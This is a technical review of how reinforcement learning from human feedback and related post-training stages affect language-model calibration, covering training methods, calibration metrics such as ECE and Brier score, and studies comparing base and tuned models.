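# Effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback on calibration and syntactic sensitivity in language models

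## Preference training and the two effects in question

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The method became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and credited RLHF in the announcement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) treats it as one part of post-training, the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text.

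Researchers have attributed two side effects to this kind of training. First, a model's test scores can rise while its calibration, the agreement between its confidence and its accuracy, gets worse. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. The claim about scores goes back at least to Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), who argued in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that for large models RLHF hardly reduces ability and often improves it. The second effect is far less certain. Preference optimisation, meaning any training on comparisons between answers, may lead a model to give more weight to a sentence's meaning and less to its syntax. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) discussed both effects in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*, but they offered the point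 about syntax as a guess and left open whether the effects share a cause.

### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary (about 32,000 of them in Meta's early LLaMA models) and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 therefore has probability 0.4.

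Between the raw scores and the probabilities sits a setting called temperature. If $z_i$ is the raw score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, then

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

Suppose that there are only three possible tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9% at $T=1$, 87%, 12% and 2% at $T=0.5$, and 51%, 31% and 19% at $T=2$. Temperature changes the gaps between the probabilities but not the ranking of the tokens. By convention, temperature 0 means always choosing the top token. The same model can therefore appear cautious or very confident depending on the temperature the user chooses, so any measurement of its confidence has to hold temperature fixed.

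### From base model to RLHF

A language model is first trained to predict the next token in a huge body of text. This training minimises the average of $-\log p$, where $p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024, *RLHF Deciphered*). The average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If a phrase continues one way in a third of cases, the best probability for that continuation is one third. The result of this stage is a base model.

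Base models make poor assistants because users often don't want a faithful imitation of text. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should have information about the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its replies on the subject. Lambert illustrates the difference between a base model and an assistant with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training Llama 3.1, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

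**Supervised fine-tuning** is the first step in turning a pretrained model into one that follows instructions. The model still learns to predict the next token, but now trains on example prompts paired with example answers. Developers usually compute the loss only on the answers, so the model learns to produce answers rather than prompts. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired 40 contractors to label data and write demonstrations, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts.

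This stage also introduces the chat template, a fixed layout in which special tokens mark where the user's and assistant's turns begin and end. Ordinary pretraining text doesn't teach a base model what to do with these tokens. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to answer when it sees them, and every later stage uses the same layout.

Demonstrations have a limit, which is that they show the model one acceptable answer without showing that another would be worse. Comparisons do show this, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that they are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues trained a **reward model** on the rankings. A reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The usual way to connect such numbers with human choices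 is the Bradley–Terry model, on which the probability that a person prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A-r_B))},$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Equal scores mean a coin toss. A lead of one point means that people prefer $A$ about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Only the gap matters, so a score has no meaning on its own.

The score reflects the labellers' approval, so correctness affects it only to the extent that labellers noticed it and cared about it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to "human values" in any broader sense.

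In the next stage, **reinforcement learning**, the language model writes answers to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels), and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then raises the probability of the tokens in answers that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of those in answers that scored worse. It is called "proximal" because it limits how far each update moves the model. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, this stage gives the model no target answer to imitate. The model receives one score for the complete answer, and that score does not indicate how probable the answer should be.

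The reward model only approximates human judgement, and a long enough search will find answers that it scores too highly. Developers therefore subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities drift from those of the starting model, normally the supervised checkpoint (the copy saved after supervised training). A coefficient, $\beta$, sets the penalty's weight. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model among the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate. It also preserves variety, they write, since the model could otherwise collapse onto single answers with high reward.

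Models described as trained with "RLHF" have not all gone through this exact sequence. Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, skipped supervised training on human demonstrations and started from a model trained by context distillation to behave as if a fixed introductory prompt preceded every conversation. Ouyang and colleagues mixed some ordinary next-token training into the PPO stage to limit declines in performance on standard language tests.

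### DPO and RLVR

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues started from the same goal as RLHF, high reward with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and derived the optimal model for any given reward. Conversely, any model is optimal for some reward, which depends on how much more probable the model makes an answer than the starting model did. The reward also includes a term that depends only on the prompt, but this cancels when one compares two answers. The language model can therefore serve as its own reward model.

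DPO takes a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer and increases the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model. Suppose the starting model gave the preferred answer a probability of 2% and the rejected one 4%, and the model in training now gives them 4% and 2%. The preferred answer's probability has doubled and the rejected one's has halved, so the implied reward gap is $\beta \log 4$ in favour of the preferred answer. Pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly have more influence on the update. The objective depends only on this gap, so both probabilities can fall as long as the rejected answer's falls faster.

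In theory, then, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum. In practice, DPO in its basic form learns from a fixed collection of answer pairs, whereas PPO learns from answers the model has just produced, and the two methods can produce different models.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program determines the reward by checking whether the final number in a mathematics problem is right or whether a piece of code passes its tests, without using human preferences. Lambert traces the name to the Tülu 3 project in autumn 2024. Tülu 3 used supervised fine-tuning on roughly a million examples, then preference optimisation on roughly a million pairs, then RLVR on about 10,000 prompts. RLVR had a much larger role in training DeepSeek's R1, a model built for step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek followed the main RLVR stage with another round of supervised training and then a final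 stage of reinforcement learning that combined automatic checks with preference reward models. Training recipes have since grown more elaborate, and Lambert notes that the developers of the most complex models have not published the full details.

### Why a base model and its chat version are a poor comparison

Comparing a released base model with its released chat version on the same test does not isolate the effect of RLHF. The two releases differ in supervised data and chat format as well as preference training, and recent chat models have often had RLVR too. Any of these could cause a difference in calibration or syntactic sensitivity.

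The chat format is hard to hold constant. A chat model receives a bare question inside its template, but a base model tends to be unstable when given one, so researchers put a few worked examples before the question. The formatting of those examples then carries over into the answers. To address this, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) prompts each base model with two versions of three examples, one that keeps lists and Markdown emphasis and one that removes them without changing the content. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, cites work suggesting that much of what chat tuning adds to a model is concentrated at the template's special tokens. If so, testing a chat model without its template could hide part of the change under study.

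Laubrock's own experiment shows how a change can be wrongly attributed to preference training. Laubrock asked six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. On average, their answers distinguished the two less well after post-training. Two of the models had checkpoints from each stage, and in both the change arose during supervised fine-tuning. Someone with only the base and final versions could easily have attributed the change to preference training.

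A clean comparison therefore needs checkpoints of one model before and after each stage, tested on the same questions with the same prompt format and temperature. The difference between the supervised checkpoint and the DPO or PPO checkpoint then shows the effect of the preference stage. Such series are now public for several model families. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists them for OLMo 2 at four sizes between 1 and 32 billion parameters, for OLMo 3, for Tülu 3 and for Zephyr, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes another. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, also released versions trained with RLVR directly from the base model, so researchers can study that stage without supervised fine-tuning in between. Other developers release less; Qwen 3 32B, which Ettinger and colleagues use for comparison, has no public base model.

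Even when both are public, a base model is not always the parent of the chat model. *Coopshift* (2026) gives the example of InternLM2, which has two public base versions at 7 billion parameters. The supervised model descends from one, and the other has had additional pretraining, so a researcher who picks the wrong one also measures the effect of that extra training.

The names of the training stages can also mislead. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into the later part of Olmo 3's base training, so its "base model" has already had some of what supervised fine-tuning usually provides. Supervised checkpoints, in turn, may indirectly reflect preference training. According to Lambert, the example answers for Tülu 3 were mostly synthetic and drew on models such as GPT-4o, which had itself been through preference training. If a model picks up some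 effects of that training by imitating the answers, comparing the supervised and DPO checkpoints would understate what preference training does.

The preference stage usually introduces new prompts along with its new objective, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effects. Separating them requires training separate copies of the same starting model on the same prompts, one under each objective.

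## What it means for a language model to be calibrated

A language model is perfectly calibrated if, at every level of confidence, the share of its answers that are right equals that confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, express this as a condition on probabilities, which in plain notation is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

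Calibration is a property of a set of answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, so it cannot show whether 70% was the appropriate confidence. A model can be calibrated on one set of questions, such as trivia, but not on another, such as arithmetic.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a correct prediction. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses more than one standard. For ordinary text, it counts a prediction as correct if it matches the next token of the original. For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the prediction must be the letter of the correct option. A model can be well calibrated by the first standard but not the second, because accurately predicting how often text repeats a common misconception may lead it to put too much confidence in that misconception on an exam.

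Confidence can take any value from 0 to 100%, and few answers share exactly the same value. Researchers therefore sort answers into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each. A reliability diagram plots these pairs, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Guo and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues warn that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin contains, so a point far from the diagonal may represent a few answers or thousands.

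Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by weighting each bin's gap by its size. For $N$ answers in $M$ bins,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}_m$ their accuracy and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ their average confidence. Suppose that a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers a confidence of 90%, and 45 of those are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 60%, and 24 of those are right. Accuracy among the 60 is 75%, a gap of 0.15. Accuracy among the 40 is 60%, so there is no gap. The ECE is $0.6 \times 0.15 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.09$.

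All of the error in this example comes from the more confident answers, but a reader can't tell that from the ECE alone. The formula also uses absolute values, so a model that is too cautious could have the same ECE of 0.09.

### Accuracy, discrimination and the Brier score

A more accurate model can be worse calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network made fewer errors than a small network of an older design, but its ECE was 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for the small network. Calibration can also improve with little gain in accuracy. Zhu and colleagues tested the Pythia family of base models on MMLU, where models of every size did barely better than guessing. As the models grew, their ECE fell steadily and their confidence moved into a narrower and lower range.

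Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Perfect separation gives 1, and confidence unrelated to correctness gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, describe it as "indifferent to calibration".

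The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared distance between confidence $c_i$ and outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower score is better. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that this is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the best expected score comes only from reporting the true probabilities. ECE lacks this property, a criticism that *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also mentions. The table shows why the property matters by keeping the 100 answers above fixed and changing only their confidence.

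| Confidence in the 60 answers / in the 40 | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 60% (original) | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 |
| 69% / 69% (average accuracy) | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 |
| 99% / 69% (sharpened) | 0.18 | 0.246 | 0.58 |
| 75% / 60% (corrected) | 0 | 0.209 | 0.58 |

The model was right on 69 of the 100 questions. If it gives every answer a confidence of 69%, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for spotting errors because right and wrong answers get the same confidence. Its Brier score is still slightly better than the original's, since the gain in calibration outweighs the loss of discrimination. A Brier score alone therefore doesn't show whether calibration or discrimination has changed. Kadavath and colleagues sometimes found that the two moved in opposite directions, and they report AUROC and ECE as well.

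Sharpening does the opposite kind of damage by shifting probability towards answers that were already likely, as lowering the temperature does. If each of the 100 questions has two options, halving the temperature turns 90% into 99% and 60% into 69%. The answers and the order of the confidences stay the same, so accuracy and AUROC don't change, but ECE doubles. Someone who acts only on answers with at least 95% confidence would have acted on none before sharpening, but would act on 60 afterwards, a quarter of them wrong.

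With three or more options, sharpening can slightly change how questions rank by confidence. Suppose the options have probabilities of 46%, 44% and 10% on one question, and 44%, 28% and 28% on another. Halving the temperature raises the top option to 51% on the first question and 55% on the second, so the second question now ranks higher.

A single adjustment can often repair this sort of miscalibration. Guo and colleagues cut the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% by choosing a better temperature, without changing any of its predictions. Poor discrimination is harder to fix, because rescaling cannot separate right answers from wrong ones if the model gives both the same confidence.

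### Three kinds of confidence

An image classifier gives each class a probability, and its confidence is the largest of them. A model that writes text has no single equivalent measure of confidence.

*Answer probability* is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of an answer. Measuring it requires the model's token probabilities, which commercial services often don't provide. *Sampled agreement* is the share of repeated samples that give answers with the same meaning. Anyone who can ask a model the same question many times at a temperature above 0 can estimate it. *Stated confidence*, the only one of the three that users normally see, is what the model expresses in its reply, as a number or in words such as "probably".

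A model might answer the question "What is the capital of Australia?" with these probabilities: "Canberra" 40%, "It's Canberra" 20%, "The capital is Canberra" 10%, "Sydney" 25% and "It's Sydney" 5%. Its most likely reply has an answer probability of 40%, but over many samples, about 70% of its replies will name Canberra. When the prompt asks for a confidence, the same model might write 95%.

One question isn't enough to tell which of these numbers is calibrated, so suppose the same pattern holds on a hundred questions and the model's most common answer is right on 70 of them. The model is then perfectly calibrated by sampled agreement, overconfident by 25 points by stated confidence, and underconfident by 30 points by answer probability. A claim that a model is "well calibrated" is therefore incomplete unless it names the kind of confidence.

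Real models show the same divergence. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, drew 50 answers per question from five commercial models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.52 by stated confidence and 0.20 by sampled agreement. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 0.20 and 0.35. Claude Opus 4.6 was therefore better calibrated than GPT-5.4 by stated confidence but worse by sampled agreement.

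Claude Opus 4.6 gave its most common answer in about 84% of samples on average, but that answer was right only 48% of the time. Agreement among samples measures consistency, and Wang and colleagues note that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Whether consistency matches accuracy therefore needs to be tested.

Outside researchers do most of this testing. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include them.

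### Grouping answers by meaning

The 70% for Canberra is the sum of the probabilities of three wordings. Treating all five replies as separate answers would overstate the model's uncertainty about the city, because the replies name only two cities. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) bases its method on this step, calculating the probability of a meaning as the sum of the probabilities of all the sentences that express it.

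Length causes a related problem. Because token probabilities multiply, a reply of ten tokens at 90% each has a probability of only 35%, so a longer way of saying the same thing will usually look less confident. Some researchers correct for this by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which would be 90% here. But the mean is not the probability of any particular event, and Kuhn and colleagues note that the correction has little theoretical justification despite its practical success.

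To group the samples, Kuhn and colleagues put two answers together if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing as answers to a question about France's capital, though not in isolation. A smaller language model judged each pair. When the researchers labelled 300 generated answers by hand, they found that its judgements were correct 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. The remaining errors affect the confidence, because splitting one meaning into two groups makes agreement too low and merging two meanings makes it too high.

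Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use such groups to define *semantic calibration*. Let $B$ be a rule that assigns every possible reply $z$ to a question $x$ to a class of meaning. In their experiments, a strong language model does this by reducing each reply to a short standard answer. The semantic confidence is the total probability of the likeliest class,

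$$c(x) = \max_k \sum_{z:\,B(x,z)=k} p(z \mid x),$$

and that class serves as the model's answer. The model is semantically calibrated if, among questions with a semantic confidence of 70%, this answer is right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level. No one can list every possible reply, so Nakkiran and colleagues estimate $c(x)$ from samples at temperature 1.

Small samples bias this estimate upwards. If a model is evenly split between two answers, one of them will usually lead by chance in any ten samples, and the leader's share will average about 62% instead of 50%. Wang and colleagues avoid this by choosing the leading answer from one half of the samples and measuring its share in the other half. That method is biased downwards, because the leader in the first half is not always the model's most likely answer. The choice of method made little difference at 50 samples per question,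 where the two estimates gave ECEs within 0.02 of each other across 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of wording because the prompt lists the options and the model answers with a letter, which is a single token. Kadavath and colleagues found that large base models were well calibrated in this format. They would not expect calibrated probabilities for full answers that the model hasn't seen listed, since "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" would split the probability of the same answer. Replacing one of the listed options with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse.

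However, the probability a model gives an answer letter measures its confidence in a choice among the given options. A model might pick Canberra as Australia's capital by ruling out the other options, yet answer Sydney when no options are given. Good calibration on letters is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on free-form answers, and a change in letter calibration after preference training is weak evidence of a similar change in free-form answers.

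### How bins and accuracy affect ECE

The number of bins can raise or lower ECE. Wide bins hide errors that cancel out when averaged. Suppose half the answers in a bin have 82% confidence and 90% of them are right, while the other half have 88% confidence and 80% of them are right. Confidence and accuracy both average 85%, so the bin shows no gap. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) demonstrated this effect on ImageNet, a large image dataset, where finer bins revealed errors that coarser bins had missed.

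Narrower bins hold fewer answers, so chance alone can produce a gap between confidence and accuracy. For a perfectly calibrated model with ten answers in a bin at 80% confidence, the gap will average nearly 0.10. With a thousand answers, it will average about 0.01. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) confirms that binned ECE can overestimate the true error, and that the least biased number of bins depends on the sample size.

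Researchers also don't agree on how to draw the bins. Zhu and colleagues use ten of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten with equal numbers of answers, so their ECEs are not strictly comparable. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) compared the rankings that result from 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. The average rank correlation was only 0.37 with equal-width bins and 0.59 with bins that adapt to the data.

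ECE is especially sensitive to the choice of bins when it is computed from stated confidence, because models tend to state the same few numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that switching from equal-width to equal-count bins changed ECE on MMLU by up to 0.037, even though the answers and stated confidences were the same. A difference in ECE of 0.02 or 0.03 between models may therefore come from the binning.

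ECE also changes when accuracy changes and confidence doesn't. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that ECE is $|a-q|$ for a model that has accuracy $a$ and gives every answer the same confidence $q$. If confidence stays at 90%, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% cuts ECE from 0.30 to 0.10. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) cautions that very high accuracy makes uniformly high confidence look harmless. A model that is right 97% of the time and always 99% confident has an ECE of 0.02, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

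Yang and colleagues propose comparing models at matched accuracy. One method uses only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Another reweights the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy equals the other's. They also have both models rate the same pool of candidate answers. In 72% of 120 comparisons, at least one of these methods reversed the original ECE ranking.

A reversal in ranking doesn't prove that the original ranking was wrong. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time and always 80% confident is perfectly calibrated, while a weaker model that is right 60% of the time and always 70% confident has an ECE of 0.10. Reweighting the stronger model's answers to 60% accuracy raises its ECE to 0.20, because its confidence still matches its real accuracy of 80%, and it now ranks below the weaker model.

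A simpler way to compare a model before and after preference training is to read ECE alongside accuracy and average confidence. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. So if training raises both accuracy and ECE, and the model is overconfident in every bin before and after, its average confidence must have risen by more than its accuracy.

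## Answer probabilities before and after preference training

RLHF tends to change a large model's test scores less than it changes the probabilities behind its answers. Bai and colleagues compared base models of several sizes with their RLHF versions on seven benchmarks, including MMLU, the trivia set TriviaQA and a test of predicting the last word of a passage. They ran the tests zero-shot, with only the question, and few-shot, with worked examples before it. Small models lost accuracy after RLHF. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did about the same few-shot, and did better zero-shot on every benchmark except TriviaQA.

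This pattern suggests that RLHF mainly taught the larger models how to respond to a question without worked examples. Such examples teach a base model much the same thing, and once the base model had them, RLHF gave no further advantage.

In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model and the RLHF version did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions from exams written for people. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mostly from pretraining. RLHF greatly improved scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can tell true answers from popular misconceptions, but OpenAI had not checked whether the RLHF data contained questions from that test.

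### The first measurements, 2022–2023

Kadavath and colleagues ran what they called a "quick experiment" on RLHF versions of their own base models, trained by the same process that Bai and colleagues used. Unlike the base models, the RLHF versions looked badly calibrated. The researchers then divided the raw scores by the same temperature, 2.5, for three different evaluations, and most of the miscalibration disappeared.

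On a question with two options, this correction lowers a confidence of 99% to 86% and one of 89% to 70%. If the corrected confidences match accuracy across their whole range, the uncorrected ones must already have been higher for answers that were more likely to be correct. So the RLHF models had kept much of their discrimination, and their confidences were mainly on the wrong scale, as expected if RLHF had sharpened their probabilities.

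Kadavath and colleagues published calibration curves for these models but no ECE, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with later results. They also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not correct.

OpenAI made the effect widely known a year later. Its researchers took the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to the letters A, B, C and D on a subset of MMLU questions, sorted them into bins, and compared the probabilities in each bin with the share of those letters that were correct. They described the pretrained model as "highly calibrated" and wrote that post-training "hurts calibration significantly". The two versions had done equally well on exam questions, so a loss of ability is unlikely to explain the drop in calibration.

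The comparison can't show what part of post-training was responsible. OpenAI said it had fine-tuned GPT-4 with RLHF but withheld the training method, the data and the model's size. No one outside the company could tell how much supervised fine-tuning came before the reinforcement learning, or repeat the measurement at each stage.

In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) measured calibration before and after RLHF on a model whose training history they knew. They started from the base model LLaMA-7B and made a second starting point by fine-tuning it on 12,379 instructions with example answers. They then trained two models from each starting point, one with PPO and one with their own method, SuperHF. Both methods use a reward model, but SuperHF uses it only to pick the best of a batch of the model's own answers. It then trains the model to imitate that answer through ordinary next-token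 training, with a penalty for drifting from the starting point.

To measure calibration, they took the probabilities of the four answer letters on MMLU, sorted them into ten bins of equal width, and calculated the mean squared distance between the calibration curve and the diagonal:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m)^2.$$

Unlike ECE, this measure squares the gaps, and as they describe it, a bin with few answers counts as much as a full one.

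| Starting model | Before | After RLHF | After SuperHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.0212 | 0.0162 | 0.0158 |
| LLaMA-7B with instruction tuning | 0.0081 | 0.0102 | 0.0050 |

The square roots of these numbers are easier to interpret. The instruction-tuned model's typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 9 percentage points, compared with 10 after RLHF and 7 after SuperHF. RLHF therefore raised the calibration error slightly, and most of the difference between the two methods comes from the improvement under SuperHF. Citing only the last two values in that row, 0.0102 and 0.0050, can give the false impression that RLHF doubled the model's calibration error.

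RLHF starting from plain LLaMA even improved calibration, reducing the typical gap from 15 points to 13. This is only weak evidence that RLHF is harmless, because that run didn't significantly raise the reward on new prompts and is therefore a poor test of side effects.

### Open models with and without a chat template

The GPT-4 result could in principle have come from the prompt format used with tuned models. Researchers usually test these models inside a chat template, where a reply often begins with a word such as "Sure" instead of an answer letter. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the effect of training from that of the template by testing six open models on MMLU in three conditions: the base version, the tuned version with the same plain prompt, and the tuned version inside its chat template.

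| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template | ECE, base | ECE, tuned without template | ECE, tuned with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
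| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Every tuned model was more accurate but worse calibrated than its base version. Average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.19 without the template and to 0.22 with it, so more than four fifths of the total increase occurred without the template. The template's share is a little uncertain because the two prompts differed in wording as well as layout. The plain prompt introduced "a multiple-choice question (with answer)", whereas the chat prompt contained an instruction to answer the question.

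The tuned version of Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.42 inside its template, the same as a model that gives every answer 100% confidence and is right 58% of the time. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe an ECE calculated over all four options, but on that measure such a model would score only about 0.21. Their table therefore appears to use only the chosen answer. If so, the tuned model's confidence was almost always close to 100%.

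In each family the smaller model has the higher ECE after tuning, but it also makes more mistakes, which leaves more room for overconfidence. When a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, so its ECE can't exceed its error rate. The difference in ECE may therefore not mean that tuning harms calibration less in larger models.

As a share of that ceiling, ECE depends much less on model size. Inside the chat template, both Llama models have an ECE of a little over half their error rate. The share is 89% and 82% for the two Qwen models and close to 100% for the two Gemma models. It varies far more between families than between sizes within a family. One likely reason is that the developers used different training recipes, though the families also differ in their base models.

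Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then looked at how a chat template could add to overconfidence. They showed each tuned model a question with one of its four options as the proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and measured the probability it assigned to "true". The proposed answer appeared in the assistant's turn in one version of the prompt and in the user's turn in the other. The probability of "true" was on average 16 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The difference ranged from 7 points for Qwen3 30B to 31 points for Gemma 3 4B.

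The researchers call this an "ownership bias". Despite the name, the experiment doesn't require a model to recognise its own work, because the researchers inserted all four options in turn, whether or not the model would have chosen them. The answer's position in the template raised its probability. Kadavath and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a language model usually has no explicit way to tell its own tokens from somebody else's, but a chat template provides one.

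However, when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of "true", the template lowered ECE for three of the six tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B and both Qwen models). Tuning had a more consistent effect. On this measure too, every tuned model was worse calibrated than its base version, with or without the template.

### Which training stage does the harm?

These six comparisons are between the base model and the finished product, so they measure the combined effect of everything the developers did in between. Studies that examine the stages separately disagree about which stage damages calibration.

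Zhu and colleagues blamed supervised fine-tuning. In 2023 they fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on equal amounts of data from two instruction sets, Alpaca and OpenAssistant, and measured ECE after each of three passes through the data. They tested the models on ordinary text, facts from Wikipedia and MMLU. An OpenAI model generated Alpaca's instructions and answers from 175 examples written by people, while volunteers wrote OpenAssistant.

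Calibration generally got worse with more supervised training, and training on Alpaca hurt it most. The researchers suspect Alpaca's narrow range is to blame, because its answers form dense clusters by meaning while OpenAssistant's are more evenly spread. But after one pass through OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than LLaMA had been, and this gain disappeared only with further passes.

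Zhu and colleagues began the preference stage with the Alpaca-tuned model. They trained a reward model on GPT-4's rankings of answers from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a weaker model. Three passes of PPO did not significantly increase ECE further on any of the three tests. They tentatively concluded that RLHF might do no additional harm to a model that has already been instruction-tuned.

Their own results give reason to doubt that this comparison of the two stages is fair. To save computation, they ran PPO with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small number of added ones. LoRA also largely protected calibration when they used it for supervised fine-tuning, with further passes through the data often changing ECE by only about 0.001. The most harmful supervised run had updated all the weights. So the difference between harmful supervised training and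 harmless PPO may be partly due to LoRA.

Zhu and colleagues also report ECE and accuracy after PPO but not how much the reward rose, so their run may have barely changed the model, in which case its calibration would have barely changed either. PPO is hard to get working at this scale. When Mukobi and colleagues tried a range of settings on models of the same size, only 15% of their RLHF runs increased the reward.

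The miscalibrated starting point matters less. An overconfident model has less room to get worse, but its ECE can still rise until it equals the error rate. If GPT-4 detects factual errors that people miss, its rankings could make the reward a better guide to correctness than human choices would, and the experiment would be a milder test than RLHF with human labellers. The rankings could also make the reward a worse guide, because a reward model can learn to favour GPT-4's style over a much weaker model's without learning anything about correctness. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

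Supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations can't be the only cause of the poor calibration. Bai and colleagues skipped that step, and the RLHF models that Kadavath and colleagues trained the same way still looked badly calibrated.

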